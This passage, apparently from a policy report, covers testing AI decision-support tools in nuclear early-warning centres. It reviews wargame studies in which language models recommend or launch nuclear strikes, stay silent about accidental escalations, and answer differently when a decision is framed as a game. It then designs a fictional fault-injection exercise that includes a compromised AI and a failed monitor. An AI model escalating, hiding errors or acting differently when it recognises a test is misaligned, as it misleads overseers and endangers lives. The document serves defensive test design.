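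The format explains some of the remaining difference. Jensen and colleagues asked one multiple-choice question at a time, so no crisis could build up. Their scenarios also used real countries, and models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The gap could reflect differences in the countries' actual policies, and the study has no human answers to show whether experts would vary in the same way.

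The other August study, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), shows how much small changes in wording can matter. It gave nine models a board-game crisis in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. In a version where the player was winning anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

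Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when he presented the same decision as a move in a game. Presenting a decision as a game can therefore change a model's output, just as recognising a test can. A decision-support tool that answers readily in a labelled exercise might refuse to discuss a real attack, leaving the crew without it. Exercises could check for this by also giving the tool the same scenario without the exercise label.

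In all these games, the model recommends or chooses what a country should do. A warning aid has the narrower job of assessing whether the missiles are real and reporting its confidence. A model could do one job well and the other badly, for example by advising caution about war but misreading a radar track. The rates of nuclear use in these games therefore can't be used as estimates of false warning rates.

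The games also rarely include a fault. The closest equivalent is Payne's accident rule. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The game disclosed the accident only to the side that had it. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

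Payne sees this as a known human bias, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances. That may be too harsh on the models, because Claude deliberately went beyond its announced intention in most of its more aggressive moves, which gave an opponent good reason to suspect that an unexpected escalation was intentional. The silence of the side that had the accident is more worrying, because that side knew the truth and could have said so. The accident changed what a country did, but it did not put false data on anyone's screen, alter a model or disable a monitor.

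### Rehearsing a scenario before people play it

Games between models can still save exercise designers considerable effort, because human teams need hours for a single game and people with experience of nuclear operations are scarce. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from models. Payne argues that models could play thousands of games across many scenarios if researchers first establish where the models' reasoning matches human reasoning and where it does not.

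Rehearsal needs less of this groundwork because it is meant to find defects in the scenario. Jensen and colleagues, for example, added "none of the above" to the options when they repeated a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had left out. Human players would probably have wanted that option too, and discovering the gap after flying in 60 officials would have been expensive.

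Before a warning exercise, designers could have models play the crew to help find flaws in the scenario, such as a clue that gives away the false alert at once, an inject that contradicts the ground truth, or a message that arrives before the event it describes. They could test different wordings and deadlines, running each several times, to see which details change the outcome. If every run ends the same way whether or not the fault is present, the scenario may be too easy or too leading to test anything.

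Language models playing the crews may miss problems that would confuse people, such as a crowded screen or an ambiguous tone of voice on the telephone, so a short trial with a few human players should follow the rehearsal. The rehearsal also cannot predict how many human crews would accept a false alert. If 30% of simulated crews accepted it, designers would learn that the alert sometimes convinces a language model, but they would still need to test human crews to find out how often people accept it.

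## A worked exercise with all four faults

Grey Lantern is an invented exercise that illustrates how a force could test a crew and an AI system against all four faults. Its countries, sensors and numbers are fictional. Its design draws on civilian manuals for exercise planners and on research into fault injection, in which testers put a controlled error into a system and record what happens.

Some engineers inject faults into systems while customers are using them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces this practice, known as chaos engineering, to a set of tools at Netflix. A video service can tolerate a brief outage, but a false attack warning on a live nuclear network could start a real alert. Grey Lantern therefore runs on a separate copy of the warning network, with no connection to live systems.

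### The players and their equipment

Arden and Velmar are nuclear-armed neighbours in a border dispute. A missile from Velmar would reach Arden's capital in 15 minutes. Arden watches for launches with an infrared satellite and with a border radar that can detect a rising missile about two minutes after launch. An AI system merges the two feeds and drafts an assessment. The monitor, a separate program, checks whether the draft matches the sensor messages received and whether each feed is still live. It cannot distinguish a false satellite track from a true one.

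The players sit in three rooms. A five-person warning crew assesses the alert, a three-person intelligence cell adds context, and four advisers brief a retired official who plays Arden's leader. The warning crew can open each raw feed and telephone the radar site on a line that bypasses the AI system.

The telephone line lets the crew find the truth after the data link has failed. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) injected communication faults into groups of cooperating AI agents and found that a group could recover lost evidence only if an unaffected path to it remained. Human crews may be better than AI agents at improvising such a path, but an exercise that cut every path would only measure how well they guess.

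In every run, Velmar launches a research rocket away from Arden. Velmar gives notice of the launch a week earlier. The rocket gives the AI something to report even when there is no fault.

### Fifteen minutes with all four faults

*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's guide for civilian exercise planners, recommends a master list of events showing who starts each one, who receives it, what the planners expect the players to do, and when. The list for Grey Lantern also gives the ground truth (in this run, there is no attack) and a check that could expose the fault.

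| Minute | What the players see | What is true | Check that could expose the fault | Sound response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The satellite feed shows two tracks, one heading away from Arden and one towards its capital | The first is the research rocket. The second is false data | The launch notice lists only one rocket | The crew opens a conference and reports one unexplained satellite track |
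| 1 | The AI draft reports a missile "confirmed by satellite and radar", with 94% confidence | Radar has reported nothing. Staff have substituted this draft to imitate a compromised model | The radar feed is empty, and radar cannot see a missile this early | The crew removes the claim of radar confirmation before forwarding the draft |
| 2 | The radar feed shows one object heading away | Radar has found the research rocket and nothing else | The crew compares the radar heading with both satellite tracks | The crew tells the conference that radar does not support the second track |
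| 3 | The same radar picture stays on the screen | The link has dropped and the picture has stopped updating | The clock on the radar picture has stopped | The crew announces the loss of radar data and telephones the site |
| 4 | The monitor panel reads "normal" | The monitor stopped checking before the alert began | The panel shows that its last check was six minutes ago | The crew disregards the panel and switches to its fallback |
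| 5 | An AI summary gives the intelligence cell three reports of a missile | All three come from the draft at minute 1 | The analysts open the original reports | The cell reports that it has no independent evidence of an attack |
| 6 | The radar operator says by telephone that the site is tracking one object | The object is the research rocket | The crew asks for its heading | The crew reports the heading and asks the operator to search along the false track |
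| 8 | The leader's office calls to ask whether the attack is confirmed | There is no missile | The advisers ask what each sensor has detected, leaving out the AI's draft | The advisers recommend against a launch while the search continues |
| 10 | The operator reports that the search found nothing | A real missile would be visible by now | The crew confirms that the radar itself is working | The crew reports a false alarm and sends a correction to everyone who received the draft |

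A crew that knows its equipment should be able to spot the clue at minute 1 without a telephone call, because radar could not yet have confirmed anything. But a busy officer may see the word "confirmed" and carry on, which is the mistake this inject is meant to measure.

The call at minute 6 can mislead the crew. If they ask only whether the site can see the launch, the operator can truthfully say yes, and the crew may take the research rocket as confirmation of the missile. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a fault-injection study of AI agents that use software tools, requires evidence refuting a planted error to come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concern the same object and event, be independent of the fault, and be sufficient to contradict the error. The operator's answer does not meet these conditions because it concerns a different object, which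 only the heading reveals.

He and colleagues also included a fault in their study only if an agent could have found the contrary evidence with its normal tools before it first used the false information. Grey Lantern's staff should apply the same rule by timing a rehearsal of the telephone call. If nobody can get the radar heading before minute 8, the crew has no fair chance of giving the leader's office the right answer.

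Staff also need to log when the evidence reached each crew. In the experiments by He and colleagues, contrary evidence appeared in 44 of the runs in which an agent acted on the planted error. It arrived before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs, so in the other 27 the agent could not have been ignoring it at first use. If a warning crew forwards the AI's claim at minute 4 and telephones the radar site at minute 6, it has checked too late, which a quicker routine might fix. A crew that telephones first and still forwards the claim has disregarded the answer, which suggests that it trusts the AI too much.

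The run continues until the correction has reached everyone who received the false report, which was the slow step in Hawaii in 2018.

### The same screens with a real missile

In some runs, Velmar launches a missile at Arden's capital along with the research rocket. Without faults, both sensors detect the missile and the AI reports it correctly. The four faults together hide the attack. The satellite feed gives the missile a false heading away from Arden, and the AI draft describes two research rockets confirmed by two sensors. For one minute the radar feed shows an object heading for the capital, then freezes, but the monitor still reads "normal".

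The same checks work in both versions. A crew that telephones the radar site and asks for the heading of every object will learn that one is coming towards Arden. If a crew has learned to distrust the AI and doesn't make the call, it may wrongly conclude that the whole alert is another glitch. Petrov's rule of thumb would be right when the track is false but wrong when it is real.

A US Department of Defense test guidebook (DoD, 2025) describes how one-sided scoring can make a hypothetical chemical-attack detector unusable. If developers penalise it heavily for missed attacks, it may produce too many false alarms. Crews scored only on false alarms would also adapt, but towards missing real attacks, and probably faster than software does.

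### Fifteen conditions out of forty

Each of the four faults can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. Each combination needs a version with a real attack and one without, which makes 32 conditions with the AI. Conditions without the AI have no model to compromise and no monitor to fail, so only false data and communications loss remain. Their four combinations, each with and without an attack, add eight conditions, for a total of 40.

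Suppose staff want ten runs of each condition, though the right number depends on how small a difference they need to detect. At two runs a day, all 40 conditions would take 200 working days. If each crew plays five times, the exercise would need 80 crews, which is probably more than any warning service could spare. The set below has 15 conditions, which would still take 75 working days and 30 crews.

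| Faults | With AI, no attack | With AI, real attack | Without AI, no attack | Without AI, real attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| False data | Run | Omit | Omit | Omit |
| Model compromise | Run | Omit | Not possible | Not possible |
| Communications loss | Run | Omit | Omit | Omit |
| Monitor failure | Run | Omit | Not possible | Not possible |
| False data and communications loss | Run | Omit | Run | Run |
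| Model compromise and monitor failure | Run | Omit | Not possible | Not possible |
| Communications loss and monitor failure | Run | Omit | Not possible | Not possible |
| All four | Run | Run | Not possible | Not possible |

Running each fault alone shows its separate effect. With only false data, the AI correctly reports a track that appears only in the satellite data. With only a compromised model, the AI misreports the research rocket as a missile, although both raw feeds show it heading away. When only the radar link fails, the working monitor warns that the picture is out of date. When only the monitor fails, there is no other fault for it to detect, so those crews should do about as well as crews with no fault.

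In each of the three pairs, one fault removes a safeguard against the other. Losing the radar link makes a false satellite track harder to check. A failed monitor gives no warning that the draft cites a radar report that never arrived, or that the radar picture is old. The set does not pair false data with monitor failure because even a working monitor could not have recognised the false track.

Research on software testing gives some support for this choice. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary of research by the American standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures require three or more. NIST also warns that testing every pair is not enough, because some failures appear only when more conditions coincide. The run with all four faults gives limited protection against missing such failures. However,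 nobody has shown that warning crews' mistakes follow the same pattern as software failures.

The smaller set gives less certainty about causes. If crews do far worse with all four faults than with any of the three pairs, staff will need further runs to find out whether the harm comes from an untested pair or from three or more faults together. Statisticians have other ways to reduce the number of runs, such as a design in a NIST handbook that covers four factors with 12 runs instead of 16. Such designs usually rely on the assumption that effects involving three or four factors at once are small, which is a bad assumption here because normal accident theory predicts the opposite.

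The runs without AI are the control for the tool itself. Crews see the two raw feeds, use the telephone and follow their written fallback. If they reject the false track more often than crews facing all four faults, the faulty AI has made detection worse. If crews with a sound AI recognise a real attack faster than crews without one, the tool has a benefit to set against that harm. Crews who have used the AI for years may have lost some skill with raw data, so this comparison measures how well they cope without the tool today, not how well crews worked before they had it.

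### Random order and hidden conditions

Staff should assign conditions to crews at random. If every crew began without faults and finished with all four, any decline could come from tiredness, and any improvement from practice. Each crew should also face the conditions in a different order, so that tiredness and practice don't always affect the same condition.

A scenario works only once per crew, because players who have seen a research rocket accompanied by a false track will look for it next time. Five runs per crew need at least five scenarios. One might replace the rocket with falling space debris, and another might put the false track in the radar feed and cut the satellite link. Some scenarios will be harder than others, so staff need to rotate them among the conditions, or they might mistake a difficult scenario for a harmful fault. Crews also talk to one another, so staff should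 ask them not to share details until the last crew has finished.

The AI's developers should not see the scenarios either. The US manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024) requires testers to withhold a set of test data from developers, and that set must allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

The crews know they are in an exercise, but not whether the alert is real within the scenario or which faults are present. Staff should not tell them the mix of conditions, since players who know that each crew gets exactly one real attack can work out the rest by elimination. More than a quarter of the conditions in the set above contain an attack, so staff should add some quiet shifts with no alert so that crews expect attacks less.

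People who know the answers can give them away. The American planning guide treats planners as trusted agents who normally do not play, and ShakeOut's *Controller/Evaluator (C/E) Handbook*, a template for earthquake exercises, keeps the scenario document away from players. In Grey Lantern, even the person who plays the radar operator does not need to know which faults the crew faces, because he has a separate display and reports only what it shows. The people who score the recordings should also not know which condition a crew was in, as far as the recordings allow, though a crew without AI will know that it has none.

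Small technical differences can also reveal a fault. If data take an extra second to arrive whenever staff have altered them, an attentive officer may notice the delay. Zhou and colleagues avoided a similar problem by sending the messages in their fault-free runs through the same injection software, which passed them on unchanged.

They also checked whether each planned fault had reached its target, and the staff of Grey Lantern should do the same. If a technical error kept the false track off the crew's screen, staff should repeat the run and not count it as a test of false data. If the track appeared and nobody looked at it, the run counts, because crews in a warning centre can overlook a track.

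### Realism against repeatability

The exercise should use whole crews who do this job, working at copies of their own consoles with their own checklists. Studies of control-room crews, reported in slides published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found that poor teamwork does more harm as tasks become more complex. Testing officers one at a time on an easy fault could therefore miss teamwork problems that would matter in a complex one.

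The alert should interrupt other work. A run lasts about half a day, and the crew spends it dealing with routine launches, a satellite that needs maintenance, shift paperwork and phone calls from people who want answers. Once the alert begins, the exercise does not pause for discussion.

The exercise should use the version of the AI that is in service, with the same screen and user training, to avoid the doubts about realism that arose in BOUNDAR(ies). Good scores for the model alone would not be enough, because the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures may not match performance in operations. The DoD manual likewise requires testers to assess the AI together with the rest of the system and its users, including whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. As issued in December 2024, however, the manual does not apply to generative AI, so it would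 cover software that classifies tracks in Grey Lantern but not a language model that writes the draft.

Crews can be compared only if they face the same problem, which is difficult to arrange with a realistic AI because a language model may word its assessment differently each time. Staff can show every crew in the model-compromise runs the same prepared draft, but if the deployed tool also answers questions, answers from the untouched model behind it might contradict that draft and reveal the fault. Staff would have to prepare the answers as well or switch off the questions, which makes the tool less realistic.

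The crews' own decisions cause a similar problem, since two crews who act differently at minute 3 could face different crises by minute 8. Grey Lantern therefore delivers every inject at a fixed time for the first ten minutes and allows free play only afterwards. The American guide also allows contingency injects, which controllers use to prompt players who have not acted. These are useful in training, but in a test a prompt could give away the answer. The call from the leader's office at minute 8 is acceptable because every crew gets it at the same time.

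Staff must also decide how long each fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults, and bases its fault types on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. In the main set, the radar link stays down. A later set could restore it at minute 9, and the crew would then have to decide whether to trust the picture again. An intermittent link might be harder still, because the crew would be tempted to abandon its fallback each time the link recovered. Unlike the false track and the lost link, the compromised model has no known precedent in nuclear warning, so its effect on the screen is the most speculative part of the scenario.

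The most realistic version would use serving crews and a deployed system, and a government would almost certainly classify the results. A second, open version could run the same 15 conditions with retired officers, an invented console and a commercial AI model, so that outside researchers could criticise the method and try to repeat the results. Its error rates might not carry over to serving crews, but a government could check this privately by comparing the two versions on a few conditions.

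If a force can run only one version, it should probably choose serving crews and accept secrecy, because the main uncertainty is how trained people behave with a tool they know well. After each significant update to the AI, it could repeat a smaller set of runs with either no faults or all four, each with and without a real attack. At ten runs per condition, this would take 20 working days, so a force that updated its model every month would spend most of its time testing.

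### Safety rules

Every message, file and screen in Grey Lantern carries an exercise label. The crews know they are in an exercise, so the label can stay visible without revealing whether the missile is real in the scenario. The network attaches the label to everything the AI produces, including summaries. Staff keep it out of the model's input text to make the exercise harder for the model to detect.

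The label is a backup to the separation between networks. Eurasia Review points out that writing "exercise only" in an AI's instructions does not restrict what it can do, and that the systems receiving its requests must enforce the limit. Exercise accounts should therefore work only on the exercise network and expire at the end of each day. If a later exercise has to use a real radio or aircraft, Eurasia Review says the permission should name the approved effects, the responsible authority and the end time. Any move from rehearsal to operations should require a separate human decision. The test described earlier, of whether exercise material can cross into operations, should come before the first run.

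Anyone can stop the exercise with an agreed phrase that staff never use as an inject. In a sample plan for an exercise in the city of Eugene, published by the National Academies, a controller who learns of a real emergency broadcasts the words "real-world emergency", then tells the safety controller, the senior controller and the exercise director where it is and what help is needed. In Grey Lantern, the same phrase clears every screen and closes the telephone lines. The country's real warning centre stays fully staffed throughout, and a liaison officer there can stop the exercise if a genuine alert begins.

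An exercise in a closed building with no radio traffic gives other states little to misread. The risk rises if a force runs the scenario within a larger exercise that moves aircraft or sends messages over real links. Eurasia Review describes how a rival could mistake a precaution for preparation to attack, and how its response could then feed into the next assessment. Before such an exercise, the government should announce the dates and confirm that the notice has reached the duty officers who watch the other state's sensors. The notice need not reveal the scenario, but it should include a telephone number those officers can call at any hour.

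## What counts as a meaningful result

Grey Lantern's staff would have a log of what every crew saw, said and did. Before the first run, they need to decide which measurements to take from that log and which scores would be good enough. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive for all British defence projects that include AI, also recommends that each requirement come with "meaningful measures of acceptable performance" in tests and in operations. Nuclear warning seems to have no public equivalent. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to use more AI in NC3.

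### Seven measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| False warnings accepted | False warnings that the crew reported as attacks ÷ all false warnings shown |
| True warnings rejected | Real attacks that the crew dismissed or missed ÷ all real attacks |
| Time to detect a fault | Time when the crew first says something is wrong − time when the fault reached its screens |
| Decision time left | Minutes from first alert to impact − minutes until the correct assessment reaches the leader − minutes needed to carry out an order |
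| Match between confidence and accuracy | Average of (stated probability of attack − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 for none |
| Success of the fallback | Runs in which the crew switched to the fallback and reached the right assessment in time ÷ all runs in which it needed the fallback |
| Time to restore trusted data | Time when the crew confirmed the repaired data with an independent source − time when it stopped trusting the old data |

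Some crews will reach the deadline without deciding whether to accept the warning. Staff should count these runs separately, because indecision during a real attack has much the same effect as rejecting the warning, but during a false alarm it is a milder error than accepting the warning.

Detection times are misleading if staff leave out the crews who never noticed the fault. Suppose three crews notice it after two, three and four minutes, and two never do. The average for the first three is three minutes, which leaves out the 40% who failed. The median of all five is better. It is four minutes if the failures are counted as the longest times, and staff should report the number of failures with it. They should also count how often crews report a fault that isn't there, since a crew that suspects everything will detect real faults very quickly.

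Decision time left shows whether a correct answer came soon enough to be useful. In Grey Lantern, a missile would arrive after 15 minutes. If the crew reports a false alarm at minute 10 and the forces need three minutes to carry out an order, the leader has two minutes left to decide. A negative number means the leader had to decide before the correction arrived.

The Brier score measures how far officers' stated probabilities are from what happened, and lower is better. When there is no attack, an officer who puts the chance of one at 90% scores 0.81, and one who says 20% scores 0.04. An officer who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not there is an attack. The score also depends on how well officers tell attacks from false alarms, so staff need a separate check on confidence alone. If officers say 80% in ten runs and only five contain an attack, they are overconfident by 30 percentage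 points.

The fallback's success rate depends on which runs are counted. If crews need the fallback in ten runs, switch to it in six and succeed in five, it worked in 83% of the runs in which they tried it but only 50% of those in which they needed it. A leader could expect the 50% rate, because the 83% measures only how well the written procedure works once crews switch to it.

A short restoration time is a bad result if the feed's data are still wrong. Many teams in the 2023 wargame planned quick repairs to a weakness they did not know how to fix, and crews might do the same. Staff should therefore also record how often crews resume using a feed that is still faulty.

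### Two crews and a misleading error rate

Suppose two crews each face 20 false warnings and 20 warnings of real attacks. Crew A rejects 19 of the false warnings and accepts 18 of the real ones. Crew B rejects all 20 false warnings but accepts only 4 of the real ones. In an exercise that used only false warnings, crew B would look better, scoring 100% to crew A's 95%. Over all 40 runs, crew A makes 3 mistakes and crew B makes 16.

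Crew B's better result on false warnings could easily be due to chance, because a crew that accepts 5% of false warnings on average will still reject 20 in a row about 36% of the time. The 16 missed attacks are too many to be plausibly explained by chance.

The difference matters to a leader who hears "no attack". Crew A says this in 95% of false alarms and 10% of attacks, so its report cuts the odds of an attack by about 90%. Crew B says it in every false alarm and in 80% of attacks, so its report cuts the odds by only 20%.

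Combining both kinds of error into one score does not solve the problem. The DoD manual on testing AI-enabled systems lists three common measures: accuracy (the share of all answers that are right), precision (the share of positive reports that are right) and recall (the share of real cases caught). Accuracy and precision both depend on how many real attacks the test contains. Here half the warnings are real, and accuracy is 92.5% for crew A and 60% for crew B. If only one warning in 1,000 were real, crews with the same error rates would have accuracies of 95% and 99.9%. A crew that always answered "no attack" without looking at its screens would also score 99.9%. Crew A's precision would fall from 95% to under 2%.

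Recall, the share of true warnings that players accept, does not depend directly on the mix of true and false warnings in the exercise. Neither does the share of false warnings they accept, though players who expect more attacks may behave differently. An exercise should report these two figures together. How to weigh them is a policy decision. A government that would retaliate only after the first explosions loses less by rejecting a true warning than one that plans to launch before the missiles arrive.

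### How many runs a claim needs

Twenty runs without a failure sound reassuring, but a crew and AI system that failed 14% of the time would still produce 20 clean runs about one time in 20. Statisticians express this as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of independent runs, all without a failure

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at two runs a day |
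| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% or more | 20 | 10 working days |
| 5% or more | 59 | 30 working days |
| 1% or more | 299 | 150 working days |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 6 years |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 | About 60 years |

These numbers are for a single condition, such as false data with a lost radar link. One failure in the first 20 runs would raise the upper bound from 14% to about 22%.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for nuclear warning. The 1980 Senate count found four serious false alarms in 18 months, or about 27 per decade at that pace. If crews accepted 1% of them as real, the chance of accepting at least one in a decade would be 24%. Today's rate of serious alarms may be quite different, and a crew's mistake would still have to get past the conferences and the president. But even a force that had spent 150 working days testing one condition without a failure could conclude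 only that its failure rate was probably below 1%, and a rate just under 1% would carry almost the same risk.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and runs by the same crew are not. If each crew plays five times and its results are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), 59 runs provide about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 5% to nearly 9%. Averages can also hide a few bad crews. If three crews out of 30 fail every time and the others never do, the failure rate is 10%, the same as if every crew failed one time in ten. The remedy would be to retrain the three crews if only they fail, but probably to change the tool if every crew sometimes does.

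Comparisons also need many runs, unless the difference is large. To tell a 20% error rate from a 10% one, staff need about 200 runs in each arm, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. By the same standard, they could detect a rise from 10% with 20 runs per arm only if it reached about 50%, and with the ten runs per condition in Grey Lantern only if it reached roughly 70%. Normal accident theory predicts large jumps when faults combine, so ten runs could be enough to find the worst combinations, but they would miss most smaller effects.

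A test that finds no decline after a software update may therefore have been too small to detect one. STRATCOM's testing instruction addresses this problem for nuclear weapons. Hayes explains that it treats the first estimate of a weapon's reliability and the yearly check for a decline as different statistical problems. A service that cannot run enough tests must request a waiver in writing, stating the risk, the decline that its smaller test could still detect, and what it will do to reduce the risk. Reports on AI exercises could include the same information. For example, "We found no decline, and would probably have missed any rise in errors from 10% to less than 50%" is more informative than "no decline found".

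Exercises can thus find flaws and compare designs, but they cannot certify very low failure rates. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) has met a similar limit. It warns that the difficulty of verifying AI may create safety risks that are "difficult to quantify", and that it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation". This means designing the system to limit the harm a wrong output can do. In a warning centre, the raw radar feed and the separate telephone line serve that purpose, and an exercise can show whether crews use them.

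### What each outcome justifies

| Outcome, from least to most demanding | Evidence needed | Decision it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw found | One run in which staff can establish what happened | Fix the flaw or restrict the tool |
| A fix confirmed | Clean runs on fresh scenarios | Lift the restriction that the flaw caused |
| A measured gain over the control arm | Enough runs of both arms, with false warnings and real attacks | Choose this design over the alternative |
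| A bounded failure rate | At least 59 clean, independent runs for a 5% bound | State a maximum failure rate for the tested conditions |

A single case is enough to show that a flaw exists, without statistics. If one crew forwards a false claim of radar confirmation because the screen doesn't show that the radar feed is empty, the problem is real, however often it occurs. Looking for flaws is therefore the most useful thing a small exercise can do, although failing to find any is weak evidence that none exist.

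Staff cannot confirm a fix by replaying the scenario that exposed the flaw, because the crew will remember it and the developers may have adjusted the software to that case alone. They need to run new scenarios, and how many depends on how often the flaw caused a failure. If it misled half the crews, five clean runs would be unlikely without a real improvement, but staff would need 29 if it misled one in ten. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, since retraining a model can damage abilities it already had. Changes to crew messages need the same two tests, because a new message telling crews to compare every alert with radar might stop them accepting false alerts but slow their response to a real attack.

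A gain over the control arm shows that crews do better with the AI than with whatever the control crews had. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with simpler technology and with changes in organisation or doctrine. Another arm could give crews a clearer radar display and no AI. If those crews did as well as the crews with AI, the case for the AI would be much weaker, even if it had clearly outperformed the old equipment.

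An upper bound on the failure rate supports the strongest claim, but only for scenarios like those tested. For example, 59 runs without a failure on false satellite tracks do not bound the failure rate for false radar tracks.

### What voids a result

Several problems make a good score worthless:

- Someone warned the players about the fault, or the developers saw the scenarios.
- Staff chose the pass criteria after seeing the results. Seven measures in 15 conditions give 105 results, and if staff compared each with last year's, about five would look like real changes by chance alone.
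- Staff dropped awkward runs, or kept adding runs until the score looked good enough and then stopped.
- The developers have changed the model since the test. The DoD manual requires test plans to track versions of models and data, and programme managers to set criteria for when a fielded system needs testing again.
- The test equipment differed from the real system in ways that nobody examined. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse such differences and make up for them.
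- The AI recognised the exercise and behaved differently because of it.

A bad score is often still meaningful when the test had problems that would undermine a good one. If players who knew about a false track still reported an attack, their failure is stronger evidence of a flaw than the same failure by an unwarned crew. A flaw in last month's model may remain in this month's, so staff should check for it again before dismissing it. Reviewers should therefore check the conditions of a pass more strictly than those of a failure. In practice, the pressure is usually to scrutinize failures more, because people who dislike a result have more reason to look for faults in the test.

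### Whether a bad result should block deployment

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, argued for speed in its January 2026 AI strategy. In it, Hegseth wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He argued that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks".

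This argument has some force even for nuclear warning. If a new tool really reduced false missile tracks, every month of delay would leave crews with a less accurate one. Strict pass marks can also reject good systems. If the rule is no failures in 59 runs, a system with a true failure rate of 1%, far below the 5% maximum the rule is meant to guarantee, would still fail the test 45% of the time. Allowing one failure in 93 runs gives the same guarantee and cuts that figure to 24%, but requires 34 more runs.

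On the other hand, a command that can ignore a test has little reason to look hard for flaws, and the harm from a mistake in nuclear warning could be irreversible. Existing American rules require a test to be finished, but not passed. According to HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E completes its evaluation. The 30-day target would also leave very little time for crew exercises, since the reduced set of Grey Lantern runs takes 20 working days and 30 calendar days contain about 21 working days.

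The case for speed looks weaker in a warning centre than elsewhere. The public text of the strategy does not mention nuclear systems, and crews can keep using their present sensors and procedures while a new tool is delayed. Blocking deployment would be reasonable if the required test is missing, or if staff have confirmed a flaw that crews can neither notice nor work around. A small statistical shortfall could lead to more test runs or to limited use. A senior official could overrule a block, but only with a signed explanation like the waivers STRATCOM requires.

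Only a law could put such a rule beyond the board's reach. Congress has shown some interest in regulating military AI, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported one step. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for more in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The objection to legislation is that technical standards age quickly. In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Under Secretary Emil Michael tells senators that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating" and expects such policies to change more often. A law could avoid this by requiring the test and naming who must sign off on it, while letting testers set the pass marks.

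### Who should judge, and what to publish

The command that runs the warning centre has a good claim to judge the results because its officers know what a normal shift looks like, already have the clearances and will have to use the tool. But they may also have spent years asking for it, which would give them a stake in its success. The developers understand the model best but have even more to lose from a bad result. The UK Ministry of Defence handles this conflict of interest for AI models by having a separate verification team do the final check with its own data.

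In the United States, that role would naturally fall to DOT&E. However, the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that although a reorganisation had streamlined some processes, DOT&E's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites the auditors' concern that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". It would be sensible for the command to write realistic scenarios, for independent testers to set the criteria and score the recordings, and for the developers to explain failures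 without grading them. This would work only if the testers had enough nuclear and AI specialists.

There are strong reasons to keep the scores secret. A rival who learned that crews accept 30% of convincing false tracks would know that deception can work, and one who learned that crews reject most real warnings might think a surprise attack more likely to succeed. Hayes reports that STRATCOM withheld even some unclassified parts of its testing instruction because together they would have revealed classified relationships.

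Complete secrecy, however, prevents outsiders from telling a demanding test from a token one. A government could disclose the number of runs, which would reveal a good deal about the test while revealing very little about the system. If it disclosed that it had run 20, anyone could work out that it had no statistical basis for claiming a failure rate below 14%. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the pass criteria before the exercise. This would not reveal the criteria, but it would let auditors with clearances confirm later that nobody had changed them.

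### Whether a pass breeds false confidence

Hayes worries that reliability figures give commanders false confidence. He argues that peacetime tests cannot cover the improvisation a damaged network would depend on, because rehearsing it would undermine the authentication procedures the network exists to enforce. The West Point experiment offers some support for his worry about false confidence, since cadets followed an adviser nearly twice as often when researchers called it extensively tested.

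People can also become confident without a test. General Hyten trusted a network he could not explain, largely because it had never failed him. An exercise at least tests such confidence, and finding flaws should reduce it. Without exercises, commanders would have only the tool's reputation and the absence of accidents to rely on, which are weaker evidence.

How staff report the result probably matters a lot, because the word "passed" encourages people to stop checking. A more careful report would read: "No false warnings were accepted in 20 runs with this version of the model. The true acceptance rate could be as high as 14%. This result applies only until the next update." Researchers could test whether the wording helps by giving each version to half of the crews before a later exercise and counting how often each group opens the raw radar feed.
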